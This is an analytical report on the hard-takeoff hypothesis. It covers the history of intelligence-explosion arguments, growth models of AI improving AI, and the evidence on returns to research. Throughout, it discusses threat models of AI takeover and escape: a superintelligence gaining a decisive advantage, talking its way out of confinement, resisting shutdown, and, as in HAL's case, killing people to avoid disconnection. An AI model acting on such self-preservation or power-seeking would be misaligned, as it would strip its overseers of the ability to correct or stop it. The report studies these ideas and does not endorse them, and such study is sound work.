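# Hard takeoff and the expectation that a superintelligence would act autonomously and decisively

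## What the expectation claims and where it came from

A hard takeoff is a hypothetical event in which artificial intelligence goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it within minutes to months, too fast for people and institutions to respond while it happens. Many writers on AI risk take this possibility seriously. They expect that one superintelligence would act in the world on its own initiative soon after it came into existence, and that nobody could stop it. A superintelligence is a system that greatly exceeds the best human performance in virtually all cognitive domains, from physics to persuasion.

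It looks like a single prediction, but it contains five claims:

1. Capability jumps. AI goes from about human level to superintelligence in a short time.
2. The system is an agent. It selects actions according to their expected effect on some goal, which implies nothing about consciousness.
3. Capability becomes power. Greater intelligence brings control over money, infrastructure, weapons or people.
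4. Containment fails. Nobody can keep the system away from the outside world.
5. People cannot foresee what it will do.

Each of these can be true without the others. A program could improve over one weekend from average to far beyond any human expert and still only answer the questions people type into it, so its capability would have jumped without it becoming an agent. Chess programs have been agents for decades, since they pick moves by their expected effect on the result, and they became agents without a takeoff. A government that spends thirty years improving a question-answering system and uses the answers to outbuild its rivals has turned capability into power without a jump, and people are still in charge. Containment can fail without intelligence, as it does when a simple computer worm spreads past the machines its author meant it for. Something can also be unpredictable without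 having aims, as next month's weather is.

Forecasters now routinely separate some of these questions. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a study for the research organisation RAND, defines artificial general intelligence by "measurable task performance rather than autonomous goal-pursuit" and treats the speed of capability gain and the speed of social change as separate disputes. Believers in the danger have also divided their argument into separate claims. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest and most insistent of them, asked the economist Bryan Caplan which of a list of statements he denied. Caplan (2016) replied to each in turn and, on the first, readily agreed that AIs are not "automatically nice".

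Although the five claims are logically independent, the truth of one can make another more likely. A fast jump leaves less time to test any containment, and an agent may have a reason to escape that a question-answering program lacks. Estimating the probability that all five are true means asking how likely each is given the ones already granted. Multiplying five separate guesses as if the claims were unrelated would probably give too low a figure.

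### How fast, and by what measure

Takeoff is the passage from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence. AI Impacts, a project that collects research on the future of AI, instead describes it as AI's change from a small source of influence in the world to an overwhelming one. Defining takeoff by influence means assuming from the start that capability becomes power.

The usual scale for takeoff speed comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). According to AI Impacts, Bostrom's fast takeoff takes minutes to days, his moderate one takes months or years, and his slow one takes decades or centuries. "Hard takeoff" covers his fast range and the quicker end of his moderate range. A soft takeoff lasts years or decades and has visible intermediate stages.

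These bands don't define when a takeoff starts or finishes. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, proposed an economic test instead. A takeoff is slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19 per cent a year, and doubling in one year requires 100 per cent. At the familiar rate of about 3 per cent, doubling takes about 23 years. In a slow takeoff, then, the world would live through several years of already unprecedented growth before output doubled within a year, whereas in a fast one it would go straight from ordinary growth to that rate.

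The test can be checked, but it measures the economy rather than the technology. *A slow takeoff might still look fast*, a post on the forum LessWrong, divides the economy into a part that AI drives and everything else. The AI part can grow steadily for years while it is too small to move the total, then outgrow the rest, so a slow takeoff in the technology would look like a fast one in the economy. The measure can also fail to show a takeoff in time. Yudkowsky has said he mainly expects growth of about 5 per cent a year until everybody dies, with no boom in between.

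A smooth takeoff can still be fast. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* discusses a model by the researcher Tom Davidson. He expected about three years between AI that can do 20 per cent of human jobs, weighted by economic value, and AI that can do all of them, with significantly superhuman systems within another year. This forecast has no discontinuity and counts as a soft takeoff, but four years is still not long to write laws, build institutions and test safeguards.

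Speed matters so much to these writers because a fast takeoff could give one project what Bostrom called a decisive strategic advantage, a lead in technology and other resources large enough to permit complete world domination. A project six months ahead of its rivals has a modest head start if the passage to superintelligence takes thirty years, but if it takes a week, that project may finish before anyone else begins. A company, a government or a machine could hold such an advantage, and might not use it.

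### Two senses of autonomy

People who disagree about whether a superintelligence would be "autonomous" often mean different things by the word. Some mean operational autonomy, which is acting for long stretches without human direction or approval. Others mean self-government, which is setting or endorsing one's own ends, and many philosophers reserve the word "autonomy" for this. A driverless taxi has a good deal of operational autonomy but no self-government, since the passenger chooses the destination. A prisoner under constant guard may be fully self-governing, despite having very little operational autonomy.

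*The Ethics of the Singularity* (2015), a sceptical commentary from the Boston broadcaster GBH, argues that people have not yet made systems that are even a little bit intelligent, and that the intelligence and agency on display in Siri, Apple's voice assistant, are ours. The first claim has aged badly as a judgement of what machines can do. The second is about self-government, or where a machine's purposes come from, and better machines do not by themselves refute it. But it does little to answer the practical worry, which is about operational autonomy. A guided missile has only its makers' purposes, yet it flies without their control and can hit the wrong building. The expectation of a decisive superintelligence requires operational autonomy. It is much more doubtful that it also requires self-government, although popular versions nearly always include it.

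### From Turing to Bostrom

Alan Turing gave a version of the warning in *Intelligent machinery, a heretical theory* (1951), a talk for The '51 Society, a BBC radio discussion programme made in Manchester. He thought that at some stage we would have to expect the machines to take control in the way mentioned in Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon* (1872), where people ban machinery for fear of what it might become. *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?* (Wilks, 2019) quotes another of Turing's warnings from 1951, in which he said that people might keep the machines subservient, "for instance by turning off the power at strategic moments", but that even then we would feel greatly humbled as a species.

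Neither warning depends on machines that design machines. That idea came from the statistician I. J. Good, who had worked with Turing during the war. In *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata*, Good (1959) told an audience at IBM that a good enough machine could design a better one, and that an "explosion" would follow. He said that whether it led to Utopia or to the extermination of the human race would depend on how the machines handled the problem, so the important thing was to give them the aim of serving human beings. Good plainly had operational autonomy in mind, not self-government, since the machines would decide how to pursue an aim that people had given them.

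The best-known version appeared six years later, in Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. He argued that because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines than people can, its successors could do the same, and human intelligence would be left far behind. He concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make.

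The argument shows at most that the machine would design machines better than any one person could, but large teams do most machine design. It also doesn't specify how quickly the machines would improve. Each generation could improve on the last but take longer to do so, in which case there would be no intelligence explosion. Whether that happens depends on growth equations that Good did not write down.

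I. J. Good's paper warns about ultraintelligent machines, but it opens with the claim that the survival of man depends on building one early. Good also wrote that such a machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". An article in Gizmodo notes that people who repeat the argument usually leave out both the opening claim and the condition. Even David Chalmers, a careful philosopher, ends his quotation just before the condition.

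The mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge kept the condition in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993) but saw no hope of meeting it. His essay, written for a NASA symposium, already makes all five claims. The change would come faster than any earlier technical revolution, possibly within a day or two. The machine would not be humankind's tool, any more than humans are the tools of rabbits. The human era would end. Confinement would be impractical, because a mind running a million times faster than its keepers would have years of its own time to devise "helpful advice" that would also set it free. Beyond a certain point, people's models of the world would stop working. Vinge said he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030.

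The essay contains little argument for joining these claims together. Vinge admitted that he could offer only analogies for the aftermath, above all the rise of humankind over the other animals. He also described a scenario in which he might be wrong, where hardware progress levels off because nobody can automate the design work that sustains it, and no runaway follows.

Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, set out to turn Good's paragraph into premises that an opponent could accept or deny. He used "AI" for a system at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++" for one as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. The argument then runs:

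1. There will be AI, before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.
4. So there will be AI++, before too long.

Every line includes the qualification "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their ability to create other intelligent systems, such as a disaster, a lack of interest or a deliberate ban.

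Chalmers offered two main arguments for the first premise. One is that the brain is a machine, so people should eventually be able to emulate it. The other is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers with foresight should be able to produce it too. The second premise depends on whether the method that produces AI is "extendible", meaning easy to improve. Biological reproduction is not extendible. Neither is brain emulation, since beyond some point making the copy more faithful does not make it more intelligent. Machine learning probably is extendible, because people can improve the learning algorithm and train for longer.

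The third premise is Good's argument again. Take the first AI+, call it AI₁, and let δ be the amount by which its intelligence exceeds its creator's. If every AIₙ can create an AIₙ₊₁ that is more intelligent by at least δ, the series eventually reaches AI++. The argument depends on what Chalmers called the proportionality thesis, that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. His example of how the thesis might fail is a series in which a 10 per cent gain yields only 5 per cent in the next generation, then 2.5 per cent, and so on. The improvements never stop, but together they come to only about 21 per cent.

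Chalmers's argument is the most careful statement of the intelligence explosion in the older literature, and its conclusion is much weaker than the one people take from it. "Before long" means within centuries and "soon after" means within decades, though Chalmers thought "within years" would not be unreasonable. A soft takeoff would make every premise true. The argument also contains nothing about goals, since Chalmers measured intelligence purely by behaviour, and nothing that guarantees power. He stated explicitly that the capacity to take over the world is one capacity among many, and that it explodes only if it rises along with the capacity to build better systems. He regarded whether the two rise together as a substantive question in each case.

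In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom argued that superintelligence would probably follow human-level AI surprisingly quickly, that almost any final goal would give a system reason to acquire resources and resist shutdown, and that the first superintelligence might gain a decisive strategic advantage, after which no one could correct it. The book brought the expectation from internet forums and specialist workshops to general readers, and its vocabulary is still standard.

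### The image in film and fiction

Most people had met the idea long before that, in plays or films. In Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920), which introduced the word "robot", artificial servants revolt and kill nearly everyone. HAL 9000, the ship's computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, kills most of its crew. In the *Terminator* films, a machine turns on humans as soon as it becomes self-aware, then fights a human resistance for years.

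Researchers have disagreed about how seriously to take these stories. Good ended his famous paragraph, reproduced in flyingpenguin's blog post *Good 1964*, by remarking that science fiction is sometimes worth taking seriously. The Canadian Artificial Intelligence Association's *Controlling Super-Intelligent Machines* (1991) treated *Colossus*, a novel about a computer that controls American nuclear weapons, as a plausible scenario. Later theorists of "Friendly AI" dismissed tales of robot revolt as childish, according to The New Atlantis' *The Problem with 'Friendly' Artificial Intelligence*.

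Their version differs from the films first in the machine's motive. The stock example is a system whose only goal is to make paperclips. As Yudkowsky put it to Caplan, such a machine does not hate anybody, but people are made of atoms it could turn into paperclips, so leaving them alive would mean fewer paperclips. Some of the older fiction is closer to this than its reputation suggests. HAL kills because the crew's plan to disconnect it threatens the mission, and Colossus seizes control of the world to carry out its instruction to prevent war.

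The scholarly version also doesn't involve a war. A takeover attempt would succeed or fail quickly, and a machine that expected to lose an open fight would have no reason to start one. Bostrom has warned of a "good story bias" here, because a sudden and complete defeat makes a poor plot and audiences rarely see one. But the quick ending depends on one system having a large lead. If several systems of similar strength developed over a decade while people and institutions adapted, a long and confused struggle would be plausible again.

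## How AI that improves AI could produce a sudden jump

The usual explanation for a sudden jump in capability is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help design better AI systems, which are then more help in designing the next ones. I. J. Good's argument for an intelligence explosion had no growth equations. Later writers supplied them, and modest changes to the numbers in those equations can turn the explosion into steady growth or into growth that gradually stops.

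### Bostrom's ratio

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom expressed the speed of improvement as a ratio:

rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the effort that goes into making the system more intelligent, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. *Superintelligence 6*, a post for an online reading group on Bostrom's book, explains that he expected optimisation power to rise once AI reached human level, because success would attract money and talent. Later the system would pass what he called the crossover, after which most of its improvement would come from its own work, so every gain in intelligence would add to the effort. He also thought recalcitrance might fall, because one last insight might make everything else work, the system might read the whole internet, or its owners might buy more computers. He concluded that a takeoff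 lasting between minutes and years was likely, though he did not exclude a slower one.

How fast intelligence grows depends almost entirely on how recalcitrance changes. In *Don't Fear the Reaper*, Benthall (2017) assumed that a system contributes to its own improvement in proportion to its intelligence I, and that outside researchers add a constant amount b. If recalcitrance stays at a constant k, then dI/dt = (aI + b)/k, and intelligence grows exponentially. If recalcitrance instead rises linearly with intelligence, the top and bottom of the fraction grow together, so intelligence rises by about the same amount each year and doesn't explode. If recalcitrance halves each time intelligence doubles, dI/dt is proportional to I², and intelligence reaches infinity at a finite date.

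Bostrom's ratio is compatible with every view of takeoff because it is true by definition and he gave no units for its terms. The case for a fast takeoff therefore depends on the reasons for expecting low recalcitrance, and some of those look weak. One reader commented under *Superintelligence 6* that an AI able to read at great speed would surely have read most of the internet on its way to human level, so it would already have had the benefit. The history of language models supports this objection, since developers trained them on much of the web long before the models could match people at most work.

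The crossover may also be further off than it sounds, because improving a product does little to speed up the next improvement unless the product does a large part of its makers' work. In the post's example, Google makes its search engine 10 per cent faster, and its staff spend 0.5 per cent of their working time on searches. The improvement saves 0.05 per cent of their time, so the next one arrives only 1.0005 times as fast.

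### Returns on reinvested thinking

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) asked a narrower question than Bostrom did, which was how much thinking an AI gets back when it uses its thinking to become a better thinker. He called this the return on cognitive reinvestment and compared it to k, the average number of new neutrons that one neutron in a nuclear reactor produces through fission. The reaction dies away when k is below 1 and grows when it is above 1.

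He described three cases. In the "intelligence fizzle", k is below 1. Many search problems need exponentially more computing for each equal step in performance, so an AI that invests an amount of work w might get back only log(w), and reinvesting that would add very little. If k is slightly above 1, AI joins a world economy that already reinvests its discoveries, and growth speeds up gradually. If k is far above 1, the first system to get sustained returns improves itself quickly by rewriting its own software or acquiring more computers, without waiting for new chip factories.

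Yudkowsky's main argument for high returns was that people have never been able to reinvest their discoveries in their own brains. Agriculture, science and computers all came from essentially the same brain design. An AI could use what it learned to run faster or to run better algorithms. To illustrate this, he imagined human engineers doubling the speed of computer chips every 18 months, then imagined the engineers themselves running on those chips. The first doubling takes 18 months, the second takes 9 because the engineers now think twice as fast, the third takes 4.5, and so on, so speed reaches infinity after 36 months.

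He did not trust these figures as a forecast. They are based on the assumptions that each doubling is no harder than the last and that only the speed of thought limits chip development, when building factories and running experiments also take time. He still thought the figures hinted that research should go substantially faster if researchers could speed themselves up. He also warned against picking one historical trend as the model for AI. Exponential growth in computing power has produced only steady gains in chess programs' ratings, while exponentially growing research budgets at Intel led to exponential growth in computing power. He wanted a model of the causes behind such trends.

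### The growth equation

Economists already had a model in which ideas get harder to find. Charles Jones published it in 1995 to explain ordinary technological growth, and Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, sets out how researchers have since adapted it to AI. Let A be the efficiency of AI software, meaning how much research work it does with a given amount of computing power. Let C be the computing power, or compute, that a project devotes to AI research. Then C times A is the amount of AI labour, rather like a head count of digital researchers. Efficiency improves at the rate

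dA/dt = δ · C^λ · A^(1+λ−β)

The constant δ is the productivity of each researcher. The exponent λ, which is at most 1, captures duplicated effort. Doubling the number of researchers doubles their progress if λ is 1, but multiplies it by only about 1.4 if λ is 0.5, because they repeat one another's work and spend time coordinating. The exponent β captures how ideas get harder to find. If β is 1, the percentage progress made by a workforce of fixed size halves each time efficiency doubles, because the workforce has used up the easier ideas.

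Efficiency therefore affects its own growth in two opposite ways. More efficient software amounts to more researchers, which adds λ to the exponent on A, but it also means that the remaining ideas are harder, which subtracts β. The whole exponent is p = 1 + λ − β. Ord writes it as r, but this report uses p because other researchers use r for the returns to research effort, which is a different number.

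Dividing both sides of the equation by A gives the percentage growth rate, δ · C^λ · A^(λ−β). With compute held constant, this rate rises with A only if λ is larger than β, that is, if r = λ/β is above 1. Each doubling of cumulative research input yields r doublings of efficiency. If r is 1.5, a doubling of research input produces one and a half doublings of efficiency and, because the software is also the workforce, one and a half doublings of labour. Labour has then grown faster than the research requirement, so the next doubling takes less time. If r is 0.8, labour falls behind and each doubling takes longer than the last. If r is 1, growth is exponential.

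The example below shows how fast the acceleration can be. The figures are the author's own arithmetic, not taken from the works discussed. Suppose AI has fully taken over the research, compute is constant, and efficiency is at first growing sixfold a year. Both columns have the same r, but the second has much more duplicated effort.

| | λ = 1, β = 2/3 | λ = 0.5, β = 1/3 |
|---|---|---|
| Returns to research effort, r | 1.5 | 1.5 |
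| Exponent, p | 4/3 | 7/6 |
| Time until the pace is ten times higher | about 1.5 years | about 3.0 years |
| Total efficiency gain by then | a thousandfold | a millionfold |
| Time until the model reaches infinity | about 1.7 years | about 3.3 years |

In the first column, efficiency doubles after about 4.1 months, again after another 3.3 and again after another 2.6. Each doubling takes about 79 per cent as long as the one before, so infinitely many fit into 20 months. In the second column, the first doubling takes about 4.4 months and each later one takes about 89 per cent as long as the one before, so the pace takes twice as long to increase tenfold and twice as long to become infinite. The value of r therefore determines whether growth accelerates, but how sharply it accelerates depends on the difference between λ and β. The second column also requires far more room for improvement. If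 software could become only a thousand times more efficient than at the start, the pace there would never rise much above three times its original level.

The equation describes growth in the amount of labour rather than in intelligence, because A measures how efficiently AI does research at a fixed level of ability. Ord calls the result a labour explosion and regards it as something of a lower bound, because the AIs doing the research could also work on making their successors more intelligent, and presumably would whenever that was more productive.

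In another respect the equation favours acceleration, because it treats AI as a complete substitute for every other input to research. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) relaxes that assumption. In its model, more efficient software must make AI systems more capable, and more capable systems must then increase total research effort. Growth accelerates by itself only if r, multiplied by the strength of each of these two links, is above 1. Suppose again that r is 1.5 and that 1 per cent more efficiency brings 1 per cent more capability. If 1 per cent more capability adds only half a per cent to research effort, because experiments still need scarce computers or people still have to judge which ideas are promising, the product is 0.75, and the loop by itself slows down even though r is above 1.

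Such a link can also weaken over time. Cunningham and colleagues think it very likely that AI will be better at improving some parts of model training than others, and that this will cause temporary growth spurts. If training needs two processes that use equal amounts of compute, and AI can improve only one of them, then even reducing that process to almost no compute would only double overall efficiency. The other process would then use nearly all the compute. The researchers also model a financial loop, in which more capable AI earns more money, which buys more chips and data. That loop could relieve some of the bottlenecks, although they expect it to be slower.

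### Why the length of a round matters

The growth equation assumes that improvement is continuous, so that each tiny gain speeds up research at once. But AI research goes in rounds, because somebody has to train a better system before it can do any research, and training may take months. Ord's correction to the standard models starts from this fact. He compares the process to a microphone that picks up its own loudspeaker. If the two are 30 metres apart, the sound takes about a tenth of a second to travel back, so the volume rises in steps rather than smoothly. Treating the steps as a smooth curve does no harm when they are that short, but it can change the answer when each one takes months.

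He uses "generation time" to mean the time needed to go once round the loop. Yudkowsky's nuclear comparison shows how much this time can matter. The first reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started up in Chicago in 1942, had a k of 1.0006, and its neutron count doubled every two minutes. The doubling was that slow because about 0.6 per cent of the neutrons came late, from the gradual breakdown of fission products. If the same k had applied to the prompt neutrons alone, the count would have doubled every tenth of a second, or 1,200 times as fast.

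If the generation time is constant, capability cannot reach infinity at a finite date, however large the gains, because only finitely many rounds fit into any finite period and each adds a finite amount. Ord proved that capability reaches infinity at a finite date if and only if two conditions hold. The rounds must shorten fast enough for infinitely many to fit into a finite time, which he calls the Zeno condition, and the gains from all those rounds must add up to more than any limit, which he calls the boundlessness condition. Chalmers's series of 10, 5 and 2.5 per cent improvements, for instance, fails the boundlessness condition, so capability stays finite however short the rounds become.

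A small change in how quickly the rounds shorten can determine whether the Zeno condition holds. If the rounds take 1 year, 1/2 a year, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, their total time grows without limit and the condition fails. If the nth round instead takes 1/n^1.01 of a year, which is barely shorter, the total is finite and the condition holds.

Ord uses two extreme cases to show how little the size of the gains affects whether capability reaches infinity. In the first, the rounds follow the 1/n pattern and each multiplies A by 2^A, but capability never reaches infinity. In the second, the rounds follow the 1/n^1.01 pattern and each adds only 1/n to A, yet capability does reach infinity. By Ord's arithmetic, though, the first case is vastly faster for any practical purpose. Starting from A = 1, it passes 2,000 in under two years, and a quarter of a year later A is a number 620 digits long. In the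 second case, A is only about 15 after 13 years and takes about 100 years to reach infinity. People living through the early part of such a curve might care much more about its first few years than about whether it eventually reaches infinity.

Ord also uses an older example, from the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff in 1985. AI does the work of making computers faster, so each doubling of computer speed doubles the speed of the AI and halves the time to the next doubling. If the first doubling takes 2 years, the second takes 1, the third takes 0.5, and so on, and speed reaches infinity at the end of year 4. This is Yudkowsky's series with a longer first step, and it easily satisfies the Zeno condition because each round takes half as long as the one before.

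If no round can take less than 0.25 years, perhaps because a new generation of chips takes at least that long to make, then by the author's arithmetic the doublings take 2, 1, 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25 years. By year 4, when the original series reaches infinity, these five doublings have made computers 32 times as fast as at the start, so there is no singularity. After that, speed still doubles four times a year, which is eight times as often as at the start and amounts to 16-fold growth annually.

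Ord thinks it highly unlikely that generation times can get arbitrarily close to zero. Some loops are already very short. For example, an AI can rewrite its scaffold, the software that gives it tools and instructions, within seconds. But the scaffold is only a small part of what makes a system better, and he expects gains from rewriting it to run out quickly if nothing else changes. Better ways of training a model from scratch take months, and a successor to today's most advanced method of printing chips might take decades. His view about generation times is a judgement about engineering and does not follow from the theorem, but it would be surprising if it were wrong.

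### The phases of an explosion and its ceilings

If generation times have a floor, and each round improves capability by a constant percentage, Ord expects an intelligence explosion to go through these phases:

- Phase 0: People do the research, and capability grows exponentially at a human pace.
- Phase 1: AI takes over more of the work and the generation time falls, so the growth rate itself rises. Growth is faster than exponential.
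- Phase 2: The generation time reaches its floor. Growth is exponential again, at a much higher machine pace.
- Phase 3: Capability approaches a ceiling, and the curve flattens out.

The return to exponential growth in phase 2 depends on the assumption that each round brings the same percentage gain. If the percentage gain rises from round to round, as it does in the growth equation when r is above 1, growth keeps accelerating even with rounds of fixed length. To test this, we can keep the numbers in the first column of the table but let improvements take effect only at the end of each quarter. By the author's arithmetic, efficiency is then about 21 times its starting level after 1.5 years, compared with a thousand times in the continuous version. It is still finite at the date when the continuous version became infinite, and it reaches a thousand times its starting level before 2.5 years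 have passed. Using separate rounds therefore removes the infinity and delays the thousandfold gain by about a year.

Ord argues that growth of this kind, faster than exponential but without a singularity, is normal in models that include rounds, though it is rare in continuous models. One continuous example is dA/dt = A · log(A), which makes capability grow as the exponential of an exponential. The futurist Ray Kurzweil preferred this form because he could not see how a finite world could produce infinite knowledge. Raising the logarithm to any power above 1 brings back the singularity.

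Ord lists several limits that might stop an intelligence explosion before it reaches the limits of intelligence itself, where writers on the subject often assume it would end. The solar system has a limited supply of energy and matter, and expanding beyond it would take a very long time. Silicon chips may stop improving well below what physics permits, and the best possible neural network may be far worse than the best possible algorithm. Training data may lack what a system needs for some skills, especially knowledge that people never put into words. The explosion could also stop before any of these limits because of some limitation in the AI that began it. Even a perfect reasoner would have to run experiments to learn about the world, and it could not predict some chaotic systems.

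Benthall argued that limits of this kind make an explosion unlikely, though he did not claim that his argument was decisive. He treated prediction as a central part of intelligence and asked how a system could improve its predictions by changing only its software. It can calculate more accurately until its calculations are perfect, and faster until it reaches the limit of its hardware. But it has no intelligent way to choose better starting assumptions without evidence from the outside world. He concluded that an explosion through software alone was not a serious worry, and that policy should concentrate on access to data.

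This shows that limits exist, but not that they are close. A program may be a thousand times less efficient than the best possible program for its hardware, and in the table's first column a thousandfold gain is enough to increase the pace tenfold. The point about starting assumptions also applies less well to a system that builds a successor, because it can use everything it has learned to design the successor. Benthall's stronger point is the dependence on hardware and data, which Cunningham and colleagues treat as possible bottlenecks.

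### What the curve measures

All these equations include a number for capability, but nobody agrees on how to measure it. Chess programs' Elo ratings, for example, have risen at a roughly steady rate, so their progress looks linear. But Elo is a logarithmic scale, on which a fixed gap between two players corresponds to fixed odds of winning, so the same progress is exponential when measured by the odds of beating a player of fixed strength. Ord points out that neither description is obviously the right one.

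The choice of scale can decide whether growth counts as faster than exponential, since taking a logarithm may make the growth slower. It matters less for singularities, because if a number goes to infinity by some date, its logarithm does too. But some measures can go to infinity without anything extraordinary happening. For example, the average time between a machine's failures becomes infinite when its success rate reaches 100 per cent. Ord compares this to the time horizon published by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. The time horizon tracks how long a task AI can complete, measured by the time a person would need. An infinite time horizon would mean perfect reliability on the kinds of task in the test, but the system might still be poor at learning from experience or at original work.

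Efficiency has a similar weakness as a measure. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the narrow capabilities that help improve algorithms from the broad ones that matter to the rest of the economy. The loop can accelerate even if only the narrow ones feed back into it. AI could therefore quickly get better at making AI more efficient, and at other work that is easy to check, while improving much more slowly at tasks whose results nobody can score cleanly. That would be an explosion in A without a superintelligence, which has to surpass people in virtually every domain.

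Measuring growth as it happens would not settle what comes next, either. If some index of capability grows by 10 per cent in one month, then by 20 and then by 30, the standard equation implies that it is heading for infinity. Ord shows that this pattern could continue forever without the index reaching infinity. Returns above 1 over some period are evidence for an explosion and returns below 1 are evidence against it, but returns could change at the next level of capability. He suggests that regulators might require AI companies to report their generation times.

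### A hard takeoff without a singularity

In a hard takeoff, AI goes from human level to superintelligence in months or less, and this can happen on an ordinary growth curve. Ord gives the example of a loop that makes AI research ten times as fast but changes nothing else, so that each year brings a decade of progress. If human researchers would have needed five years to get from human-level AI to superintelligence, which would have given them time to notice and react, the sped-up research would take six months. If they would have needed fifty years, it would take five, which is a soft takeoff.

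A lower floor on the generation time has a similar effect. Suppose superintelligence is ten doublings of capability beyond human level and each generation brings one doubling. With a floor of three months, reaching superintelligence takes at least two and a half years, and with a floor of one week it could take ten weeks. Neither case involves a singularity. The figure of ten doublings is invented, and the growth equation cannot supply a real one because it describes how fast efficiency rises and does not include how much efficiency a superintelligence would need.

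## Whether the evidence points to a sudden jump

The growth equations describe what a sudden jump would require, but whether to expect one depends on facts about AI research that nobody had measured when the dispute began. For years, people argued from analogies instead, and the most influential was with the human brain.

### Brains, bombs and slightly worse machines

A human brain is three to four times the size of a chimpanzee's and has much the same parts. The two lineages separated only several million years ago. Yet humans have landed on the Moon, while chimpanzees use simple tools such as sticks to fish for termites. Yudkowsky concluded that a modest change in a mind's design can take it past a threshold, after which its abilities grow out of all proportion to the change. If AI has a similar threshold, a small alteration could turn a system of limited use into one that outthinks its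 developers.

Christiano (2018), in *Takeoff speeds*, answered that a slightly worse version of something is usually easier to build than the thing itself, so somebody will have built it first. He argued that a machine slightly worse than an incredibly intelligent one would already transform the world, with economic growth almost as fast and military power almost as great. He also pointed out that natural selection had favoured survival and reproduction in chimpanzees, not skill at engineering. AI companies select for usefulness in every version they build, so he expected usefulness to climb without a jump like the one from chimpanzees to humans. When Yudkowsky and Christiano later discussed the essay in writing, they started from its claim that the main disagreement is about the world before a superintelligence exists, not after.

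As Christiano predicted, systems far short of superintelligence came first, and people put them to work. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) describes the progress of the last few years as rapid but largely steady. In 2023 the best systems could complete only AI research tasks that take human experts a few seconds, and they now complete some that take hours or days. The paper's more than twenty authors include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist of OpenAI.

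This record counts against the idea that AI would be nearly useless until one decisive improvement. It is weaker evidence about the last stretch, because even a smooth series of machines includes a first one that can do AI research without people. In Davidson's model, as Astral Codex Ten describes it, early AIs speed up research a little, intermediate ones speed it up more, and later ones do the vast majority of it, so the late stages take much less time than one would expect from the early ones. If the slightly worse machine appears three weeks before the better one, Christiano is right that it comes first, but people still have no time to react.

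Other technologies offer a second analogy. AI Impacts spent several years searching history for sudden jumps and found ten events that each brought more than a century of progress at once on at least one measure. One was the first nuclear weapon, measured by explosive power per kilogram. Because the researchers looked for suspected cases, the ten do not show how often a typical technology jumps. The size of a jump also depends on the measure. The bomb had thousands of times the explosive power per kilogram of earlier bombs, but a single night of ordinary bombing in Tokyo earlier in 1945 had killed people on a scale comparable to an atomic bombing.

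### Whether ideas run out faster than researchers multiply

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2024) is willing to grant that machines may approach human intelligence, but disputes that their intelligence will then grow at an accelerating rate until it is orders of magnitude beyond ours. He shows how demanding this hypothesis is by comparing growth rates. At 2 per cent a year, intelligence would take almost 350 years to grow a thousandfold, and if it doubled every two years, it would take twenty years. In Bostrom's model, the same growth takes 17.9 months, and intelligence becomes infinite at 18 months.

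Rapid growth also tends to stop. The world's population rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, and a 1960 model extrapolated its growth to an infinite population by 2026. In 2019, however, the United Nations projected that the population would level off at around 11 billion by 2100.

Thorstad expects AI to slow down partly because good ideas get harder to find. He compares research to fishing in a pond without putting anything back, where the easy fish go first and each later catch takes longer. In the United States, a billion inflation-adjusted dollars of drug research produced more than forty approved drugs in the 1950s but less than one by the 2000s. Between 1971 and 2014, the productivity of research on computer chips fell eighteenfold.

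But chips kept improving at the same rate throughout that period, because the industry made up for falling research productivity by adding huge amounts of labour and money. Thorstad calls this unsustainable, and for human researchers it surely is, since nobody can go on multiplying the number of engineers. Software that does research escapes this limit, because improving the software also expands the research workforce. New ideas still get harder to find, so progress speeds up only if r is above 1.

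Thorstad also argues that an extraordinary claim needs extraordinary evidence. How much evidence is needed depends on how strong the claim is. *Rebooting the singularity*, a defence against recent philosophical critics, defines the hypothesis as a period of rapid technological progress once AI can contribute to AI research, which is far more modest than Bostrom's growth to infinity in 18 months. A hard takeoff requires more than that but not infinite growth, as Ord's example of research at ten times the present pace showed. Thorstad's argument is strong against the most extreme version, but the less extreme ones have to be settled by measurement.

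Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill have tried to measure r. Chan and colleagues, who rely on their figures, report central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9 for three subfields of AI research. All three are above 1, but the uncertainty is large. Ho and Whitfill give a 90 per cent probability to ranges of 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71 and 1.07 to 3.21. Only the third range excludes values below 1, which would mean that the loop slows down.

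Chan and colleagues averaged these estimates and asked what would happen if AI took over all the research while compute stayed the same. Better software currently halves the compute needed to train a system of a given ability about every 4.5 months. In their calculation, each further halving would take about 76 per cent as long as the one before, so after about 17 months software would be improving ten times as fast as it is today.

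The average exponent for research labour, λ, looks suspiciously high at 1.40, which would mean that doubling the number of researchers multiplies their progress by about 2.6. λ is usually capped at 1 because researchers duplicate some of each other's work. A value above 1 implies that adding researchers makes each of them more productive, so something other than their number was probably driving the progress. If we keep the same r but set λ to 1, then by the author's arithmetic the tenfold pace takes about 23 months instead of 17, which is still fast.

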